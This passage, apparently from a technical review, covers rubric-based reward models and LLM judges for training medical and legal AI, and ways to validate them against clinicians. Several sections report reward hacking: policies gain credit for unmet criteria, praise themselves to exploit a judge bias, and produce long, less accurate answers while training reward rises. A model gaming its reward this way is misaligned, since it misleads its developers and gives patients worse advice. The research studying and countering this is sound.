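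Jurisdiction matters even more in law. The rule that a court in Victoria may excuse a juror doesn't establish what a court elsewhere must do. The housing test suggests that a reward model can learn to check an answer against whatever statute it receives, but that doesn't help if the search finds a statute from the wrong state or one that has since changed. LRB also takes all its passages from a single guide, so it can't test how a reward model would handle conflicting authorities, which lawyers often have to argue about.

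A source also does not always determine the best decision. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) uses the treatment an oncologist chose as the reference, while acknowledging that other treatments may be defensible. Its reward also scores whether the policy gathered the necessary information and connected it to its recommendation. A policy that recommends a different but equally good treatment may therefore lose points for the mismatch, though it can still earn credit for its reasoning.

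An answer can also cite the law correctly and give poor advice. When ChatGPT advised the tenant with the dog, it named two statutes but missed the crucial question of whether the lease allowed only written changes. A faithfulness check could confirm every claim about the statutes and give that answer a high score. A completeness check would catch the omission only if the lawyer who wrote the reference answer had included the point.

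## What happens when a model is trained hard against an expert reward

Researchers graded most of the rubric-trained policies described so far with another rubric, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy rubrics would also have appeared to improve. Later experiments compared the reward with other judgements and found that the reward can keep rising after the answers start to get worse. This can happen because the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or because the rubric gives more points to the worse answer even when the judge applies it correctly.

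### A judge that gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions with model-written rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. To isolate the training judge's mistakes, they gave the panel the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the judge's came from the judging.

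The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and measured how much of that new credit the whole panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = sum of (w × N × J) / sum of (w × N),

where w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Otherwise they are 0. Take the rubric for the baby's fever, and suppose the judge has just begun to credit urgent care (5 points), fluids (2) and using a thermometer (2). If the panel agrees that the answer never advises urgent care but accepts the rest, the exploitation rate is 5/9, or 56%.

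The rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Under the weak judge, it also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

Some of that rise may be noise in the judge's grading. An inconsistent judge will credit a few new criteria by mistake at every check, and once the policy stops improving, those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

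On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B. Training makes wrongly rewarded answers more common, so accuracy measured before training overstates how reliable a judge will be during it. Agreement of 83% may therefore be too low, even for a cheap judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, from these runs and two similar ones in science, into three kinds of error. Applied to the baby's fever, they would look like this:

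- Accepting part of a requirement (36.0% of cases). The criterion requires the answer to recommend urgent care and explain why the baby's age matters. The answer only recommends urgent care.
- Reading in something unstated (34.6%). The criterion requires the answer to ask the baby's age. The answer remarks that fevers are more worrying in very young babies, and the judge treats the question as asked.
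- Matching the topic instead of the claim (29.4%). The criterion requires instructions for using a thermometer. The answer tells the parent to keep an eye on the fever.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. That suggests developers should split compound criteria and state exactly what an answer must contain, whichever judge they use. Lyu and colleagues likewise credit their physicians' corrections with reducing reward hacking that exploited vague criteria.

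The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, its unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, scored 76.3. Because the panel agreed with the experts only slightly more than the strong judge did, some of the 15% to 21% of credit it rejected may have been deserved, though the evidence against the weak judge is stronger.

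Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked during training as meeting a criterion. GPT-5.5 then deleted everything that met the criterion and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the substance therefore reduced credit, but surprisingly little. Some of the original credit may already have been wrong, which would make it more likely to survive the deletion.

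In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model replies only that guidelines vary by region, without asking for the location or giving a schedule, but the judge awards the credit anyway. In GRPO, this answer can earn as much reward as one that asks, so training doesn't push the policy to ask.

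Even when Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's own physician-written criteria, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell.

Judges can also reward features unrelated to the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies whose answers gained credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer praised itself. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Bonuses for particular words and for phrases of blessing lowered the score less, to 44.4 and 43.2.

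Across the experiments, policies tended to start exploiting a bias sooner if good answers already had the feature it rewarded. This is a problem for medicine, where good answers often contain reassurance and advice to see a doctor, and a judge that overvalues either will be easy to exploit.

### A rubric that prefers the worse answer

Problems remain even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 medical questions. The three panel models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

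The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the policy had traded away.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and each extra claim could be wrong. The rubrics encouraged longer answers, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

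How strongly the judges preferred the untrained model depends partly on their instructions. The researchers told them to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible in medicine, but it led the judges to penalize the specific fault that training had produced.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to how rubric scores are combined into a reward. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum raised its coverage score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, kept out of training, about whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, such as whether it clearly states an emergency referral.

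Coverage alone would have made the training look like an improvement. The size of the fall in appropriateness is less certain than its direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the scores above, including the 28.1-point fall, but a second judge, from the same family as the training judge, measured a fall of 8.2 points. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both chose the untrained model's answers more often, one in 66% of the pairs it decided consistently and the other in 94%.

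This happens because criteria in a weighted sum can compensate for one another. A policy that does poorly on triage can make up the points with easy advice. To measure the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an item from the checklist without explaining it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Recommending a needless, high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

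The fever rubric has the same weakness, as the weighted-sum scores below show. Suppose the two triage criteria (urgent care and age) form one group and the three home-care criteria form another, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria.

| What the answer contains | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care and age | 9/15 | 9/15 |
| Everything except urgent care | 10/15 | 6/15 |
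| Urgent care and fluids | 7/15 | 0/15 |
| Fluids, thermometer and comfort | 6/15 | 6/15 |

Grouping ranks the safer of the first two answers higher. But the third answer, which sends the parent for help, now scores zero, while the fourth, which doesn't, scores more. All-or-nothing groups can therefore fix one ranking error and introduce another, so whoever forms them should check how partly correct answers rank.

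HealthBench contains a similar case, in which a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician-written criteria. One requires an emergency referral that isn't buried in text, and the other requires asking for the missing context or covering the likely scenarios. A policy trained with grouped criteria replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

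### Grouping criteria and other changes to the reward

The grouping method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a question's criteria into two to five groups before training. It also gives each group a failure clause that cancels the group's points if a particular fault occurs. For a question about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, tests, and clear communication. An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent gets no points for the emergency group.

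The researchers compared this with other changes to the training of Qwen3-4B. The penalty in the table discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
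| Weighted sum, strong penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| One overall rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Grouped, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Grouped with failure clauses, moderate penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone did not cause the fall. Raising the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, although in theory it would fix the fever example. In that experiment, the researchers also removed the points for formatting and duplicate criteria and penalised needless tests, but the policy could still earn points one criterion at a time.

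Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method recovered slightly more, but its score of 36.8 was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Failure clauses contributed only about 2 points. Grouping prevents criteria within a group from compensating for one another, but a high score in one group can still offset a low score in another. The policy also kept writing answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

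A single rating for the whole rubric did about as well as ProRubric, and it also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. It is much simpler to set up but harder to audit. Another option is to score each group from 0 to 3 instead of all or nothing, which produced 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage. This would also lessen the problem with the fever answer that scored nothing.

Combining grouping with a moderate penalty looks like the best compromise in the table. It lost some coverage but kept most of the appropriateness. With a strong penalty, the policy barely changed, which protects it from a bad reward but also keeps it from learning much.

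Reinforcement learning may not be the best use of these rubrics. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on existing answers, using the one with the highest rubric score from each set of six. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. However, its score on MedQA, the licensing questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Picking good answers from a small sample leaves less room for exploiting a rubric's weaknesses than hundreds of rounds of updates do.

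Instead of regrouping criteria, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, make unnecessary and incorrect text cost something. Their method splits an answer into units of about a sentence. Precision is the share of units that an LLM judge finds both necessary and factually correct. With equal importance for coverage and precision, the reward is

reward = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

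An answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.3 scores 0.44, while one with 0.7 for both scores 0.7. If the reward measured only coverage, the first answer would score higher. To discourage repetition, the method divides the credit for each criterion among the sentences that address it, so five sentences making the same point each get a fifth of the credit and may fall below the threshold for being necessary.

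When a Qwen2.5-7B policy was trained on coverage, GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. With precision in the reward, the figure was 68.0%, and answers were less than half as long. On HealthBench questions, the preference rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. This is the largest recovery of any remedy here, but the comparison used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour short, accurate answers. The new reward favours them too, so the test was favourable to it. The judge also has to recognise false medical claims, because a confident falsehood that it accepts as true would count towards precision.

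Developers can also repair a rubric before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. For example, they could add a criterion that forbids needless high-risk tests. That would address a known loophole, while the methods above are meant to work even on loopholes nobody has noticed.

### Better judges, random omissions and early stopping

The obvious remedy for mistakes in judging is a better judge. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge kept the exploitation rate low. Overall quality still fell, but by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale rather than 2.26. The stronger judge also costs more to run, which matters when training requires verdicts on 16 answers to every question.

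Fan and Yoon instead make the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether that content is supported. The lowest score counts. If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content, the criterion earns 0.1 at most. Their full method, which also revises the rubric during training, gave Qwen3-4B an accuracy score of 13.0 on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. The checks are reasonable, but the evidence for them is thin, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without the method, and each result comes from a single training run.

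Another approach keeps the same judge but makes its mistakes harder to exploit reliably. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly ignores some of a question's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only some of the time. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable.

In a medical experiment with Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, tested the model on HealthBench's hardest questions. Without dropout, which removes about half of the grading criteria, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%. Late in training, the score from Claude averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with it. Dropout raised the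 score by 3.0 points for a model with 4 billion parameters but made no difference for one with 1.7 billion. In science, the gain reached 7.0 points for the largest model.

Dropout hardly changed the peak, which was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would do about as well without it. Dropout helps by making a late stop less harmful, with almost no downside.

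Duplicate criteria weaken random dropout. If three criteria reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the reward for layout half the time, and this worked better in both medicine and science. In medicine, however, dropout will sometimes remove the most important criterion. If a training step drops the criterion on urgent care, an answer about fever that doesn't mention urgent care can earn full marks. One precaution would be to exempt critical criteria from dropout, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

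Early stopping requires some sign that the policy has passed its best point, and the training reward doesn't provide one. Checking with stronger judges works but is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

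gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The averages are per token. If they are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7 and the other stays at −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy now writes more as it would if it could see the rubric. Training should end when the gap stops shrinking.

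In each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the highest panel score, while stopping where the training reward was highest lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap is therefore an accurate signal of when to stop, but using it made only a small difference.

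Early stopping also can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued training a policy whose answers the panel liked less than the untrained model's. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a repeat of the weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so most of the damage was done by the first check. A developer worried about this failure should first change the aggregation or add precision to the reward, then use early stopping for the judge's remaining mistakes.

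### Results from clinicians and the missing legal experiments

Almost all of these policies are small open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and other language models graded their final answers. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Clinicians might be more tolerant of long answers than these graders, or less tolerant of hidden errors.

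The results are more encouraging where clinicians have compared answers themselves. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash with reinforcement learning in simulated clinical environments. In a blind comparison of 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained version in 87.6% and the original in 10.3%. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four physicians overall preferred an 8-billion-parameter model trained with clinical rubrics to the model it started from.

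These studies show that reinforcement learning can improve medical answers as judged by clinicians, including answers from a small model trained with a rubric reward. They don't show that the LLM judges in the other experiments were wrong, because the tasks, rewards and models all differed. The most useful next test would be to have clinicians compare answers from policies trained on the same criteria, one using a weighted sum, one using groups and one using a precision term.

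None of the reward hacking experiments in this section trained a policy on legal questions. The best clue to what would happen in law comes from the other subjects in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which scored answers on four general criteria, such as whether they dealt with the main request first. Training on a weighted sum of checklist items lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Just naming a checklist item earned extra reward in medicine but not in science, where the items often required a derivation.

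A legal rubric can give points for mentioning the relevant statute, which is easy, and for applying a clause to the client's facts, which takes analysis. If most of the points were for mentioning statutes, a policy could earn them without doing the analysis. A legal team could look for this weakness before training by adding a bare statute name to one copy of an answer, deleting the key advice from another, and seeing which edit changes the reward more.

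## Testing a reward model against professional standards before use

Developers can run five checks on a reward model before relying on it. The weakest check measures how often the model agrees with experts on answers kept out of training. A second measures how often the experts agree with one another, which helps developers interpret the first result. A third, calibration, tests whether the size of a score is meaningful. In a fourth, developers deliberately edit answers to see which changes affect the score. The strongest check is to train a policy with the reward model and have experts compare its answers with the previous policy's, without knowing which is which. This is also the slowest, so the faster checks are useful for weeding out bad reward models first.

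### Agreement with experts on held-out answers

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether a model's answer met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested nine LLM judge configurations against the 997 final verdicts.

They scored the judges with a form of macro-F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met",

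F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose physicians mark 80 criteria as met and 20 as not met, and a judge calls all 100 met. It agrees with the physicians 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

In OpenAI's own check of HealthBench, the grader GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians. The best judge in the Japanese test, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.851, though on different answers and with labels that physicians had discussed. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small open model and ran without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.795, so a model's general reputation does not reliably predict how well it grades.

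How developers prompt the judge also affects its accuracy. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five set-ups on essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Putting the whole rubric in a single prompt was usually the most accurate. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with one prompt and 24% when another model had first split the rubric into weighted subcriteria. Smaller models sometimes did better when they graded a list of items one at a time, but the differences were within the margin of error. None of the tests involved medicine or law, and the judge models are now old. However, the result fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding in medicine that a single overall rating worked best as a reward.

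Agreement figures can also overstate how well a judge matches experts. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), eight clinicians helped score 75 conversations on five-point scales, and a judge counts as agreeing on the main measure if its score is within one point of the clinicians' average. A judge that always gave a 3 would agree with every average from 2 to 4. The researchers then used the disagreements to improve the rubrics. This is sensible, but a developer who does it needs new conversations for the final test. *RubricsTree* (2026), on personal health assistants, has a stricter design in one respect, because the six experts who checked its judge had not curated the rubrics. The kappa between judge and experts was 0.787.

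Perfect agreement on a rubric's criteria doesn't show that the criteria are correct. Hisada and colleagues' physicians found an original HealthBench criterion that deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. A judge that applied these criteria faithfully would score perfectly on agreement while training the policy to give worse answers.

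### When a judge matches the experts

All nine judges in the Japanese test scored higher than the 0.756 that the physicians reached with each other. But the judges' scores measure agreement with the settled verdicts, while the physicians' score measures agreement between two individuals. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both judged. If the final verdict followed them wherever they agreed, and one of them wherever they didn't, then an average physician matched it on

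0.756 + 0.244 / 2 = 88% of criteria.

The best judge's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to about 85% agreement if the verdicts were evenly split. On this comparison the judge no longer leads. But the physicians now have an unfair advantage, because their own votes helped decide the final verdicts. A fair test would add another physician whose votes didn't count toward those verdicts.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *MedHELM* with a jury of three language models. The jury and 20 clinicians rated answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The intraclass correlation between jury and clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. The test covered only 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury also had an easier target, because the researchers compared it with the clinicians' average rating, which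 is less noisy than one clinician's.

Scoring above clinicians' agreement can mean little, because BERTScore, which only measures how similar an answer is in meaning to a reference text, also scored slightly above the clinicians on the same answers, at 0.44. The jury's result varied by task. It did better than the clinicians on patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but worse on notes written from consultations (0.31 against 0.46), where even a count of overlapping words reached 0.45.

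Other studies have found larger leads for language models. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a ten-model jury checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Its kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though the intervals overlap. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury's scores for diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of expert panels, compared with 0.40 for a second set of human panels. For safety, the jury's correlation was only 0.52. The second panels rescored 30 cases, so their figures are rough, but there is fairly good evidence that language models can grade about as consistently as individual clinicians.

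The trouble is that a reward model's mistakes have different consequences from a physician's. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 5% of answers, and these are always answers with a confident reassurance that it mistakes for a safety check. It agrees with physicians 95% of the time. If a developer uses it to choose the best of 16 answers, the chance that at least one contains the reassurance is

1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56.

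If the judge gives its highest scores to falsely reassuring answers, more than half of the chosen answers will be bad. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each update makes the reassurance more common. A physician who makes mistakes on a different 5% of answers would not teach the policy this habit.

Agreement between a judge and experts can also hide a mistake they share. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often preferred longer answers, so a judge that also favored length would have agreed with them closely. Developers should therefore check which answers a judge gets wrong as well as how many, because ten mistakes that all involve missed emergencies are more worrying than thirty unrelated ones.

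### Whether the size of a score means anything

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but the size of the gap can also affect training. A scalar reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often experts prefer each answer. For example, among pairs where it gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, physicians should prefer that answer about 80% of the time.

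Suppose professionals prefer one answer to another only 60% of the time, but the reward model scores it 1.39 higher, when a gap of 0.41 would match their votes. The model still picks the majority's answer, so a test against majority labels would not reveal the problem. A policy trained on the inflated gap would end up nearly certain about a question that divides the profession. If the two answers start with equal odds and the penalty strength β is 0.5, the ideal policy prefers the first by 16 to 1 under the inflated gap and by 2.25 to 1 under the correct one.

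Checking a reward model's predicted probabilities against physicians' preferences requires many votes. For pairs where the model predicts an 80% chance that a physician will prefer one response, 100 independent votes give a standard error of 4 percentage points. Several physicians should vote on each pair, because a single vote can't show whether the decision was close or obvious.

*RewardBench 2* includes a related test with 102 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. In medicine, two equally safe replies about a baby's fever should get similar scores, and both should score well above a reply that leaves out advice to seek urgent care.

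Developers have to compare a rubric score with the score that physicians' verdicts would have produced, because a rubric score is not a probability. In the Japanese test, the average difference was 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the best judge, compared with 0.235 between two physicians. In the earlier fever example, the unsafe answer scored 0.07 higher than the safer one, a gap about half that judge's average error. Some of the error probably affects all answers to a question equally, in which case GRPO cancels it out. Developers should therefore measure the error in the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, because the policy learns from that difference.

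### Planting errors in good answers

Edit tests alter one thing in an answer and measure how the score changes. The ProRubric researchers used them to find out what raised their reward. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them on a larger scale to find out which medical errors rubrics miss.

One test for medical reward models covers 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications, invented evidence and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. OpenAI's o3 first answered questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. Two models decided which errors could plausibly occur in each answer, and another model inserted one error while leaving the rest unchanged. Software and an LLM judge checked the result. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, then examined 117 HealthBench pairs, each containing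 an original answer and its altered version. In 80% of their reviews, they found that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers measured how often the rubric scored the original higher, counting a tie as half. The result is 1 if the original always wins and 0.5 if the rubric doesn't distinguish between the answers. Suppose an answer about the feverish baby advises urgent care, asks the baby's age, and gives advice on fluids and on paracetamol for comfort. It earns 13 of the 15 points in the earlier rubric.

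| Edit | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the advice to seek urgent care | 8/15 | Original wins |
| Multiply the paracetamol dose by ten | 13/15 | Tie |
| Add a needless CT scan | 13/15 | Tie |

The rubric's result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. It can't detect the overdose, because no criterion mentions the dose.

Farrow and colleagues measured 0.599 on HealthBench and a result close to chance on HealthBench Professional. Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. The rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses were among the errors that reviewers most agreed were serious, and among those that the rubrics missed most often. Ties were still the most common result when the researchers regraded some of the HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, since even a better judge can't deduct points for an error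 that no criterion covers.

When two answers tie in training, GRPO does not steer the policy toward the one with the safe dose. The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add criteria that named the error types. These criteria caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors in a sample, but only because they listed the errors that the researchers had planted. They also led the judge to flag some genuine studies as invented. The second was to search the web for evidence on every claim in an answer. Among 380 pairs that rubrics had scored as ties, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. Used as a reward, such a check could still teach a policy to avoid true statements that are hard to look up.

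Deletions need particular care, because someone has to decide which advice is essential. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, compared a clinician's grades for the importance of 20 facts with the joint verdict of two language models. The clinician agreed with the models on 14 facts, and downgraded four of the other six from the models' rating of critical. Clinicians should therefore choose the advice to delete, at least for a sample of answers. Developers also need a harmless paraphrase as a control, since a small change in score may be noise. Hisada and colleagues' judge changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it regraded the same answers against the same criteria.

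Passing an edit test shows only that the reward model responds to the errors testers planted. A policy trained with it may learn to make other errors that the reward model misses, so developers also have to examine the trained policy's outputs.

### From a better score to a better policy

A reward model's benchmark score largely predicts how well it will perform in best-of-n selection. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers per question, and their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern among ten reward models in law.

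Benchmark scores are less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* trained policies with 17 of the reward models using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine general tests, and a comparable policy trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies at about the DPO level. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different model family or had been trained on a different kind of question. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among the top reward models.

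These experiments used general-purpose tests, and the results could differ in medicine or law. For now, a benchmark can help developers reject poor reward models, but they should use short training runs to choose among the good ones.

One option for grading the resulting policies is HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test based on clinicians' conversations. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), about a third of the cases come from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Both scores were higher than those of physicians with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

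The score includes a length penalty, and *InclusionMed* (2026) uses this adjusted version because length can influence automated grading. In OpenAI's tests, a more verbose setting added about 1,300 characters and raised the unadjusted score by 3.9 points, but the adjustment removed most of that gain. This makes the benchmark a better test than the original HealthBench for rubric-trained policies, whose answers often grow to several times their original length. But it has only about two criteria per case, compared with about 11 in the HealthBench sample that Farrow and colleagues used. Its criteria miss many errors, so a good score can't replace having clinicians read the answers.

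In a blind review, clinicians see the answers of the old and new policies in random order. The 97 cases in *ResidencyRL* were enough to establish a very large preference, but detecting a smaller one takes more cases. If clinicians prefer the new policy in 60 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. At the same rate over 300 cases, it runs from about 54% to 66%.

Even if clinicians find no dangerous answers among 300, the true rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean many dangerous answers in a widely used product. Reviewers should therefore mark dangerous answers separately from their preferences, and developers should include extra cases where danger is likely. Reviewers can also recognize the new policy's answers by their length, so developers should check whether the preference holds among pairs of similar length.

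### Guidelines, countries and professional rules

Besides using experts' agreement with one another as a professional standard, developers can check each criterion against published guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, includes such a check for HealthBench Professional. Of its 1,135 criteria, 985 make a clinical point. A language model found a supporting guideline passage for 881 of these, no relevant information for 67 and a contradiction for 28. For the other nine, the guideline described the evidence as lacking or disputed. The researchers inspected the results by hand and estimated an error rate of at most 3%.

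Most of the criteria therefore have good support, but a physician should review the 28 contradictions before anyone trains on them. Some may have arisen because a guideline changed, and others because a physician deliberately made an exception to it.

A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil. When Hisada and colleagues translated its rubric into Japanese without adapting it, one criterion still awarded 9 points for giving a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 answers from 18 models did so. When the criterion instead required 119, Japan's number, 48 of the 54 answers earned the points. This raised the total score of one unchanged answer from 0.51 to 0.84.

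These errors are easy to miss in average scores. Across all 18 models, adapting the benchmark raised the mean score by only 0.027 and left the ranking much the same. But a policy learns from individual answers, and the original rubric would have rewarded it for sending Japanese patients to a phone number that doesn't work. Legal criteria have the same weakness wherever the law differs between jurisdictions.

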